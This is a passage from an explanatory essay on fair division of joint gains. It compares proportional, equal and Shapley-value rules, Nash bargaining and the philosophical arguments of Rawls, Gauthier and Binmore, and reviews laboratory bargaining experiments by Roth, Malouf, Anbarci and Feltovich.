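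A more technical argument for proportional shares is that people can't profit by shifting contributions among themselves. Ju, Miyagawa and Sakai (2005), in *Non-Manipulable Division Rules in Claim Problems and Generalizations*, give an example with three creditors who claim 1, 3 and 3 from a firm that has 6 left. Under a rule that makes awards as equal as possible without exceeding anyone's claim, they get 1, 2.5 and 2.5. If a creditor with a claim of 3 passes 1 unit to the smallest creditor, the claims become 2, 2 and 3, and everyone gets 2. The two creditors involved in the transfer now get 4 together instead of 3.5, at the third creditor's expense. Under proportional division, the transfer gains them nothing because their total depends only on the sum of their claims.

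With two parties the argument doesn't favor any split, because Ana and Ben have 100 between them whatever they transfer to each other. With three or more, proportional division passes the test, but Ju and colleagues show that equal division does too, and so does the equal surplus split. If three people each get back what they put in plus a third of the surplus, any two of them receive their combined contribution plus two thirds of the surplus, however they divide that contribution between them. *Equal or proportional division of a surplus, and other methods* (1987) also uses immunity to transfers as one of its axioms for both equal and proportional sharing.

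Ju and colleagues add a few conditions to single out proportional division, and the decisive one is that a party with a zero claim gets nothing. That is reasonable for creditors, since a firm should pay nothing to someone it doesn't owe. In a joint project it assumes the point in dispute, because an indispensable partner may have a stand-alone worth of zero. The argument for proportional division is better when people can split themselves into several parties, because doing so increases their total under equal shares but not under proportional shares.

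Proportional division also needs a measure of what each party contributes. Suppose Ana has 6 units of material and Ben has 4, and the worth of any amount is its square. Then Ana alone makes 36, Ben alone makes 16, and together they make 100. Dividing the 100 in proportion to material gives Ana 60 and Ben 40. Dividing it in proportion to stand-alone worth gives Ana 69.2 and Ben 30.8. The equal surplus split gives Ana 60 and Ben 40, so here it matches division by material but not division by stand-alone worth.

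### Between equal division and the Shapley value

Someone who finds 65–35 too unequal and 50–50 too indifferent to what people contribute can mix them. Feys (2026), in *The Geometry of Cooperative Game Solutions*, starts from Shapley's rule that a player who adds nothing gets nothing, and allows such a player a fraction $\varepsilon$ of an equal share instead. Along with efficiency, symmetry and linearity (a slightly stronger form of additivity), this leaves only one rule for each $\varepsilon$. For Ana it gives

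$$(1-\varepsilon)\times 65 + \varepsilon \times 50,$$

so $\varepsilon = 0.2$ gives her 62 and Ben 38. Feys presents the fraction as a guaranteed minimum for members of a society who can't contribute.

Feys also proves that the efficient, symmetric and linear rules for $n$ players have $n-1$ free parameters. With two players there is one, so every such rule is a mixture of equal division and the Shapley value, though the weight need not be between 0 and 1. Anyone who accepts those three conditions for two parties therefore only has to decide how far Ana's advantage outside the project should carry over into it. Proportional division is ruled out because it isn't linear.

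Gonçalves-Dosantos, Martínez and Sánchez-Soriano (2026), in *Null Player Neutrality in TU-Games*, reach the same mixtures for three or more players in a different way. They object that giving nothing to people who add nothing would justify excluding the unemployed from social security, and cite Rawls and Sen for the view that need or membership can also be the basis for a claim. Under their weaker axiom, adding a second game in which a player contributes nothing may change that player's payoff, but the change can depend only on the second game's total, not on how the other coalitions produce it. This places no restriction on two-player games. If Ben adds nothing to the second game, its whole total must be Ana's stand-alone worth, so no other details can vary.

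Gonçalves-Dosantos and colleagues also consider players who destroy value. Suppose Ana could make 40 alone and Ben could make nothing alone, but the two can't separate and make nothing together because Ben ruins her work. Shapley's rule charges Ben 20 and pays it to Ana, while equal division leaves both with nothing. Gonçalves-Dosantos and colleagues prove that equal division is the only efficient and symmetric rule under which the payoff of a player who destroys value depends only on the total. A supporter of equal division therefore has to accept that people don't answer for the damage they do, which is harder to defend than a minimum for people who can't contribute.

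A guaranteed minimum can also drive the stronger party away. Ana stays only if the surplus is at least $\varepsilon$ times the difference between the stand-alone worths. With a surplus of 50 and a difference of 30, she stays for any $\varepsilon$. If the project brought in only 60, the surplus would be 10, and with $\varepsilon = 0.5$ she would get 37.5, less than the 40 she could make alone. The mixtures are therefore better suited to groups that people can't easily leave, such as a country, than to a voluntary joint project.

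### Bargaining power and justice

Serrano counts the Nash solution and the Shapley value as theories of fairness because both include the symmetry axiom. But Nash used symmetry to represent equal bargaining skill, and equally skilled bargainers can be in very unequal positions. Philosophers have argued since the 1950s about whether the outcome of such a bargain can be just.

In a 1955 lecture, *Theory of Games as a Tool for the Moral Philosopher*, the Cambridge philosopher R. B. Braithwaite used game theory to divide playing time between two neighbours with thin walls, Luke, who plays the piano, and Matthew, who plays the trumpet. Both are free to play only during the same hour each evening, and each would most like to play alone. If both play at once, Luke finds it worse than silence, but Matthew finds it better. Using his own rule instead of Nash's, Braithwaite concluded that Matthew should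 have more than three evenings in five, because he has less to lose if they fail to agree and both play.

John Rawls, in a 1958 article and again in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), found it absurd that Matthew should get more evenings only because noise bothers him less. He called the underlying principle "to each according to his threat advantage" and denied that it was a principle of justice, because justice can't depend on people's ability to intimidate others. He thought bargaining theory lacked a morally acceptable starting point, and he supplied one by asking which principles people would choose if they didn't know their own talents, wealth or preferences.

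Someone who didn't know whether they would be Ana or Ben, and who cared most about the worse outcome, would choose equal division, because its lowest share is 50, compared with 35 and 20 under the other two rules. But Rawls meant his principles for the main institutions of a society, not for single contracts. They apply more directly to whether Ana's 40 and Ben's 10 came about justly than to how the two should divide one project.

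Amartya Sen separated prediction from justice in *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970). Nash's solution may predict a wage correctly, but workers who would otherwise starve may agree to terrible pay, and their agreement doesn't make the pay right. Suppose an employer could earn 80 without a worker, the worker could earn nothing alone, and together they produce 100. If they split it 90 and 10, each gains 10, but a critic can still say that the employer is exploiting the worker's weak position. This is harder to correct because Nash's solution doesn't depend on the units of utility, so it can't give extra weight to the worker's greater need for the money.

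In *Theories of Justice* (1989), Brian Barry traced the dispute to two ideas of what justice is for. If justice is a truce that leaves everyone better off than conflict would, it makes sense to start from what each party would get without agreement and divide the gain. If justice means acting on terms that people could accept from an impartial point of view, bargaining strength is irrelevant. Barry preferred impartiality. One difficulty with the first idea is that it doesn't protect people who have nothing to offer and can't do any harm.

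David Gauthier also defended mutual advantage in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), but with a different starting point and rule. He argued that nobody may bring to the bargain an advantage gained by making the other party worse off than if the two had never dealt with each other. Ana's power to wreck Ben's goods, which raised her share of the original project from 50 to 70, therefore does not count. Gauthier's reason is practical as well as moral, since freed slaves would have no reason to keep a bargain that reflected their slavery.

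Gauthier's rule has each party give up the same fraction of the most it could gain. For two parties this is the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which agrees with Nash's when both value money linearly. In that case, Gauthier's split differs from Nash's only because it uses a different starting point. His condition on the starting point removes advantages that come from harming the other party but leaves those that come from talent or honest luck, so it wouldn't satisfy Rawls.

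Ken Binmore, who helped develop the models of haggling, defends a starting point that includes actual power. In *Natural Justice* (2005) and earlier books, he argues that a society's rules last only if people find it in their interest to follow them, because there is no outside enforcer. On this view, a reform that ignores what the powerful could get by refusing it will not survive, and Gauthier's condition binds nobody unless someone enforces it. Binmore doesn't treat Nash's solution as a standard of fairness, because it avoids the comparisons between people that judging fairness requires. He uses it to predict what people with a given balance of power will agree on, and he thinks their standards of comparison adapt over time until what they call fair matches the prediction. Rawls could accept much of this as an account of which rules will last and still deny that it shows which are just.

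Most of these objections apply to the Shapley value too. It also carries over an unjust starting point, and in Sen's example it also gives 90 and 10. Rawls's complaint about threats applies at least as strongly, because security levels count Ana's threat in full, however much carrying it out would hurt her. The complaint that a party loses money by disliking risk doesn't apply when the Shapley value is used to divide a sum of money.

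Barry's worry about people who can't contribute is more serious for Shapley's rule than for Nash's. Shapley's rule gives them nothing, while Nash's gives them an equal part of the surplus if their consent is necessary, which depends on whether they have a right to refuse.

### When defenders recommend each rule

In Moulin's example, Teresa, a pianist, used to earn $50,000 a year, and David, a violinist, earned $100,000. As a duo they earn $210,000.

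| Rule | Teresa | David | Condition under which it is plausible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional division | 70,000 | 140,000 | Earlier salaries measure what each puts into the duo |
| Equal surplus split | 80,000 | 130,000 | Each is entitled to their earlier salary, and both are needed for the rest |
| Equal division with a floor | 105,000 | 105,000 | The two contributions are as inseparable as two clapping hands |

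Moulin finds proportional division more convincing for a famous singer and an unknown accompanist, because audiences come mainly for the singer. It is also the natural rule for debts and shares, which people can buy, sell and split. If the duo earned only $190,000, the floor would apply, so David would keep his $100,000 and Teresa would get $90,000.

Nalebuff recommends the equal surplus split for people who negotiate voluntarily and can agree on what each would have without a deal. Coca-Cola was to buy his drinks company after helping it grow for three years, and the two sides agreed on the sales the company could have reached alone. Coca-Cola would pay full price for those sales and half price for any beyond them. Binmore's reasons for starting from the parties' actual power apply when nobody can enforce any other starting point. Gauthier's reasons for excluding what one party gained by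 harming the other apply when the parties can first agree to exclude it. Equal division without a floor, or a rule that partly uses it, suits people who have a claim as members of a group whether or not they contribute.

A rule that looks fair for gains may not look fair for losses. If the duo earned only $90,000, splitting the loss equally would leave Teresa with $20,000 and David with $70,000. Proportional division would give them $30,000 and $60,000, and the contested garment rule $25,000 and $65,000. If they earned $40,000, equal losses would leave Teresa with nothing after a year's work, and Moulin rejects the rule for this case. He finds the same rule appealing for rationing insulin, where a missing unit does the same harm to any patient.

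## How people divide joint gains in experiments

Laboratory experiments in which people bargain over real money show which of these divisions they agree on. When two parties divide cash, an experiment can't distinguish Nash's rule from Shapley's, because both predict an equal split of the surplus, but it can compare that split with other divisions. Suppose again that Ana and Ben can make 100 together and that Ben could make 10 alone.

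| Rule | Ana could make 40 alone | Ana could make 60 alone |
|---|---|---|
| Equal division | 50, 50 | 50, 50 |
| Outside option as floor | 50, 50 | 60, 40 |
| Equal surplus split | 65, 35 | 75, 25 |
| Proportional division | 80, 20 | 85.7, 14.3 |

If neither party could make more than half the total alone, equal division predicts the same split whether or not each party is guaranteed at least what they could make alone, so experiments of this kind can't distinguish the two rules. If neither could make anything alone, splitting the surplus equally also gives each party half, and proportional division makes no prediction. An even split in that case is therefore evidence for symmetry and little else.

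### Chips, lottery tickets and money

Nydegger and Owen, in *Two-Person Bargaining*, tested Nash's axioms on 60 male undergraduates, who bargained in pairs across a table. Ten pairs divided a dollar. Ten more divided a dollar, but one player could get no more than 60 cents. The last ten pairs divided 60 poker chips, each worth 2 cents to one player and 1 cent to the other. A pair that failed to agree got nothing from the bargaining.

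All ten pairs dividing an ordinary dollar split it evenly, and so did all ten pairs in which one player could receive at most 60 cents. Independence of irrelevant alternatives predicts that this cap makes no difference. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution predicts 37.5 cents for the capped player and 62.5 cents for the other.

The pairs did not divide the chips as Nash's rule predicts. Doubling the value of one player's chips only changes the scale of that player's payoff, so the rule gives each player 30 chips, worth 60 cents to one and 30 cents to the other. All ten pairs instead gave 20 chips to the player who earned 2 cents on each and 40 to the other, so that both took home 40 cents. They would have earned more in total if the 2-cent player had taken all 60 chips, cashed them for $1.20 and handed over half. Both Nash's rule and Shapley's would recommend this if side payments were possible,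 but the instructions didn't allow such payments, and nobody proposed one.

This breaks the freedom to rescale only if the players' utility is proportional to the money they get. *Game-theoretic models and the role of information in bargaining* (Roth and Malouf, 1979) removed the need for that assumption by having people bargain over 100 lottery tickets. Each ticket gave its holder a 1% chance of winning their own prize, and a player who didn't win got nothing. Since Nash's theory measures utility by choices between gambles, a player's share of the tickets is their utility, regardless of their attitude to risk. Nash's rule therefore predicts 50 tickets each, whatever the prizes are.

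*Scale Changes and Shared Information in Bargaining* (Roth and Malouf, 1982) reports an experiment in which pairs of players divided lottery tickets, with a prize of $1.25 for one player and $3.75 for the other. The players typed messages to anonymous opponents. In the eight pairs whose members knew only their own prize, the shares differed by 2.5 tickets on average. In the eleven pairs who knew both prizes, the player with the smaller prize got 35 more tickets on average, a split of about 67 to 33. Equal expected winnings would have required 75 to 25. In Nash's theory, knowing the other player's prize should not matter, because the tickets already measure the players' utilities. The averages are rough with so few pairs, but the difference between the two groups is too large to be due to chance.

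The players who didn't know each other's prizes may have been following Nash's rule, or they may have been equally dividing the only thing both could see. Roth and Malouf separated these explanations in 1982 with 46 pairs who bargained over chips. In some games, one player had to give up two chips for the other to gain one, and Nash's rule predicted 75 chips for the first and 37.5 for the second. Players who knew only the value of their own chips still settled close to 50 each.

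In Roth and Malouf's experiment, when one player earned 1 cent per chip and the other 3 cents, and both knew it, 37 of the 41 agreements that wasted no chips lay between equal chips and equal money. Agreements tended strongly towards equal money but did not always reach it, whereas Nydegger and Owen's face-to-face pairs had all split the money equally. Anonymity may explain the difference, though Roth and Malouf changed other things too.

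People do not try to equalize every quantity they can see. Roth and Schoumaker (1982), in *Expectations and Reputations in Bargaining*, review an experiment in which the prizes were chips. Players who knew how many chips the other could win, but not what those chips were worth, split the lottery tickets evenly and did not try to equalize expected chips. Any argument for equalizing expected money could also have been made for expected chips, but only money worked as a standard of comparison.

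In one experiment, two players bargained over lottery tickets that gave one a chance to win $20 and the other a chance to win $5. The split depended mainly on whether the $5 player knew both prizes, perhaps because knowing them gave that player an argument for more tickets. This knowledge is irrelevant to Nash's solution but changed the agreement, so his assumption of full information is less harmless than it sounds.

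### Limits to equality

People stop insisting on equal payoffs when equalizing them would only waste money. In one of Roth and Malouf's lottery games, one player could hold up to 60 tickets and the other up to 30, and any ticket the first player gave up was lost. Of 19 pairs, 17 agreed on 60 and 30, and one chose 30 each.

Galeotti, Montero and Poulsen (2018), in *Efficiency versus Equality in Bargaining*, studied the harder case in which an equal contract gives one party less and the other more than an unequal one would. They had 112 people in Norwich bargain in changing pairs over 22 short lists of contracts. A contract might give 50 points to each, or 40 to one and 240 to the other. Each pair had two minutes to chat and click on the same contract. They couldn't pay each other, and they got nothing if they didn't agree.

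When the equal contract also had the largest total, nearly all pairs chose it. They chose it less often as its total fell further below that of the unequal contract, and in some situations more than half the pairs took an unequal contract. If another contract was better for both players, pairs mostly avoided the equal one. They also chose equality less often when the favoured player gained more from the unequal contract, even though this increased the inequality. So we can learn little from an even split of a fixed 100 about how much people would give up for equality, because splitting it evenly doesn't reduce the pair's total.

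Galeotti and colleagues also found a violation of independence of irrelevant alternatives, the axiom that had passed Nydegger and Owen's test. If a pair would choose an equal contract over two unequal ones, each favouring a different player, independence requires them to still choose the equal contract when one of the unequal ones is removed. Equal agreements should therefore be at least as common with one unequal contract as with two, but in most of the situations they were less common. The equal contract looks like a compromise when there is an unequal one on either side, and it loses that appeal when either is removed.

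They considered the earlier test weak because the even split of a dollar was equal and gave as large a total as any other division, so a cap at 60 cents was unlikely to move people away from it. The violation matters less for Ana and Ben than for Bill and Jack, because the equal surplus split doesn't depend on the axiom when the parties can pay each other in cash.

Many of Galeotti and colleagues' pairs also found a way to be both fair and efficient. When there were two unequal contracts, one favouring each player, they played rock-paper-scissors in the chat to choose between them, and the loser almost always honoured the result. If each contract gave one player 40 points and the other 240, each could expect 140 this way, compared with 50 from an equal contract. Nash had assumed that bargainers could let chance decide like this. But when there was only one unequal contract, the pairs hardly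 ever did so.

### Unequal fallbacks

In the experiments Elizabeth Hoffman and Matthew Spitzer reported in *The Coase Theorem* (1982), one person in each pair, chosen by chance, could take about 80% of what the two could make together without the other's agreement, leaving the other with little or nothing. If Ana could secure 80 of 100 this way and Ben nothing, the equal surplus split would give her 90, an even split with her 80 as a floor would give her 80, and proportional division would give her everything. Many pairs nevertheless split the total evenly, so the powerful person gave up about 30% of the total that the other could not have withheld.

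Equal division is the only one of the four rules that fits those pairs, but the setting encouraged it. The two people in each pair sat face to face and had to sign a joint record of their agreement. In 1985 Hoffman and Spitzer let some people win the favoured position in a game of skill, and told some that using the position was acceptable. People exploited their position only when both conditions held, and the permission mattered more than the game. Even then, the favoured person ended up with less on average than they could have taken alone.

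Most later experiments kept the parties anonymous and varied the fallbacks in smaller steps. A party's responsiveness is how much its share rises for each unit added to its own fallback, plus how much its share falls for each unit added to the other party's. Responsiveness is 1 under the equal surplus split and 0 under equal division. Under the floor rule, it is 0 while both fallbacks are below half the total and 1 once either exceeds half.

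Anbarci and Feltovich (2013), in *How sensitive are bargaining outcomes to changes in disagreement payoffs?*, drew the fallbacks at random between 5% and 45% of the total and told both parties what they were. Under the equal surplus split, a fallback worth 10 more should have brought its owner 5 more. It brought about 2 more (0.4 of the prediction) when the two made simultaneous demands, as in Nash's 1953 game, and about 3 more (0.6) when they could exchange offers freely. The response was about the same in early and late rounds and under moderately different stakes.

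No fallback here exceeded half the total, so equal division and the floor both predicted that the split would not respond to changes in the fallbacks. The equal surplus split predicted about twice the response observed. Risk aversion doesn't explain the shortfall, because Anbarci and Feltovich showed that its standard forms leave the predicted responsiveness at 1 or raise it. A model in which people also care about the other person's payoff did account for the main results.

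Anbarci and Feltovich's 2017 experiment in Aberdeen added cases in which one party's fallback was worth more than half the money being divided. They paid 176 people for encoding strings of letters as numbers, and what each person earned in a round became their fallback in bargaining over £10. One person in each pair had shorter strings and so usually earned more. In about a quarter of the pairs, that person earned over £5.

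In free bargaining, the party with the better fallback would have received 43% of the total on average without a deal, and the other party 26%. When they agreed, the stronger party got 56% on average and the weaker 44%. At these average fallbacks, the equal surplus split predicts 58.6% and 41.4%, proportional division 62.4% and 37.6%, and equal division 50% each. The equal surplus split comes closest, but the average combines even and uneven agreements. When neither fallback exceeded half of the total, 42% of agreements were exactly even, and the rest favoured the stronger party by more than the average suggests.

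| | Even splits among agreements | Responsiveness in agreements |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous demands, both fallbacks below half | 54% | 0.25 |
| Simultaneous demands, one above half | 5% | 0.72 |
| Free bargaining, both fallbacks below half | 42% | 0.68 |
| Free bargaining, one above half | 8% | 0.87 |

Even splits nearly vanished when they would have left one party worse off than no deal. Responsiveness was statistically indistinguishable from 1 only in free bargaining where one party was in this position. Anbarci and Feltovich interpret this as nearly full use of bargaining power, as the standard solutions predict. But when one party's no-deal payoff is more than half the total, the floor also predicts a responsiveness of 1, so we can't tell from this result whether the stronger party got half the surplus or just enough to stay. The outside option experiment of 1989 was better suited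 to that question, and its results favoured the floor over the equal surplus split.

When both fallbacks were below half of the total, people responded to them no more strongly than in the 2013 experiment, at least in the simultaneous game, even though they could see these fallbacks as earned. Feltovich later compared earned and randomly assigned fallbacks directly and found that people responded only slightly more to earned ones.

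### Earned and invested contributions

In all these experiments the experimenter supplied the total, and people may feel differently about money they produced themselves. James Konow (2000), in *Fair Shares*, had pairs prepare letters for mailing and then asked someone to divide their joint earnings. In some pairs, one person had earned more by preparing more letters. In others, the experimenter had credited one person more for each letter. People with no stake divided the money in proportion to the work and largely ignored the arbitrary rates. People dividing between themselves and a partner kept more.

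In *The Pluralism of Fairness Ideals* (2007), Alexander Cappelen and colleagues separated choice from luck in a similar way. Each participant chose how much to invest, and chance decided whether the investment doubled or quadrupled. Pairs of participants then pooled their proceeds, and each person proposed a division. For example, if Ana invested 200 and got 800, while Ben invested 100 and got 200, they would have 1,000 to divide.

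| Ideal | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares of the total | 500 | 500 |
| Shares in proportion to what each invested | 667 | 333 |
| Each keeps what their own investment produced | 800 | 200 |

Cappelen and colleagues estimated that about 44% of participants thought equal shares were fair, 38% thought shares should be proportional to investment, and 18% thought each person should keep their own proceeds. The statistical model they used accounts for people favouring themselves, so these figures describe the views that best fit the proposals, few of which match an ideal exactly.

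In both experiments, each person's letters or investment earned the same with or without a partner, so cooperation produced no surplus. Both the Nash and the Shapley rule therefore give each person exactly what that person produced. Konow's impartial judges rejected this result when an arbitrary rate caused the difference between the two people, and so did most of Cappelen's participants. These findings are evidence that many people don't think someone is entitled to their stand-alone worth if it comes from luck. Neither experiment tested how people would divide a gain that requires both of them.

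Simon Gächter and Arno Riedl (2005), in *Moral Property Rights in Bargaining with Infeasible Claims*, studied claims that gave neither party a bargaining advantage. The better performer in a quiz earned a claim to the larger share of a sum of money, but the sum actually available was too small to meet both claims. The two then negotiated a division from strategically equal positions, for which Nash's rule predicts an even split. The claims still shifted the opening offers, concessions and final agreements in favour of the person with the larger claim. A past achievement can thus affect a division without changing what either party could get elsewhere, and a rule that uses only the worths cannot account for this effect.

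In theory, a cost already paid should not affect how two parties divide a gain. In *Promises, Threats and Fairness* (Tore Ellingsen and Magnus Johannesson, 2004), one person paid for an investment, and the other then proposed how to divide the proceeds. If both cared only about their own money, the proposer would offer almost nothing and nobody would invest. Some people invested anyway, and more did so when the two could communicate beforehand. Investors relied as much on their own threats to refuse a poor offer as on the proposer's promises, but the promises were more credible.

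An investor can lose money even when the proposer offers half the revenue, as Ana did after paying 60 of the costs. Hold-up is therefore less severe when people judge fairness by profit than when they split the revenue equally.

### Judgments by outsiders

Bargainers have reasons to settle for a division they don't consider fair, so Geoffroy de Clippel and Kareen Rozen (2022), in *Fairness through the Lens of Cooperative Game Theory*, asked people with no stake to recommend how three recipients should divide the total they could earn together. These judges saw what each possible coalition of the recipients could earn. Overall, their recommendations resembled a mixture of the Shapley value and equal division, with a good deal of noise.

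Ana, Ben and Carl had Shapley values of 63.3, 23.3 and 13.3. Averaging these with an equal split would give them 48.3, 28.3 and 23.3. Judges who mix the rules this way give Carl more than his Shapley value but less than a third of the total, which resembles the compromise rules that guarantee a minimum to someone who adds nothing. But the weight on the Shapley value varied with the worths, so the experiment doesn't support one fixed compromise for every case.

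The result also concerns three people, where Shapley's rule uses the worth of each pair. With two parties, the corresponding mixture lies between equal division and the equal surplus split. Agreements in Anbarci and Feltovich's free bargaining also fell between the two on average. The findings may be related, but judges dividing other people's money and bargainers who might lose their own could reach similar divisions for different reasons.

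### Why so many even splits

People may split the gain evenly because they follow a fairness norm, because an even split is a focal point, or because they are cautious. A focal point is a solution that people choose because they expect others to expect it, as two people who have lost each other might both go to the station clock. Caution matters when a party can lose the whole deal by demanding slightly too much.

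Caution accounts for part of the pattern. In Anbarci and Feltovich's 2017 experiment, when both fallbacks were below half, responsiveness was 0.25 with simultaneous demands and 0.68 in free bargaining, where an ambitious offer does no harm if it is rejected. The even split is a safe guess in the simultaneous game, in which 38% of pairs failed to agree, compared with 20% in free bargaining. A norm that people followed for its own sake would not depend so much on the procedure. But caution can't explain the behaviour of Hoffman and Spitzer's pairs, in which the favoured person could have taken the larger amount without anyone's consent.

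Focal points fit the finding that people favor exactly equal splits. Anbarci and Feltovich describe a 2001 experiment by Werner Güth and colleagues, in which one person could demand either 85% of a sum or a single alternative. People demanded 85% much less often when the alternative was exactly 50% than when it was 45% or 55%. Someone who simply disliked inequality would see little difference between the three alternatives. An exactly equal split has an appeal of its own, though the experiment doesn't show whether people are drawn to it as a convention or as what they owe each other.

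Rejections of a final offer are better evidence of a norm, because the person responding no longer has to coordinate with the other side or risk misjudging it. In a 2003 experiment by Armin Falk and colleagues, people rejected an offer of 20% more often when the proposer could have offered half than when the only alternative was to offer nothing. Since the offer was the same, the difference came from the alternative the proposer had turned down.

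People may follow the norm partly to protect their reputations. James Andreoni and Douglas Bernheim found in 2009 that people kept closer to the even split when others could blame an uneven one on them rather than on bad luck. That would help explain why all of Nydegger and Owen's face-to-face pairs equalized their money exactly and Roth and Malouf's anonymous pairs did not.

Norms and focal points are hard to separate because norms also shape what people expect. Roth and Schoumaker imagine a bargainer who has always received 80% because, unknown to him, the experimenter told every opponent to concede it. Anyone who meets him next and knows his record would be unwise to ask for more than 20%. Roth and Schoumaker's experiment showed that different divisions of the same prize can be stable once both parties expect them. On this account, the even split is common because strangers share no other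 expectation, and a different history could make another division just as hard to refuse.
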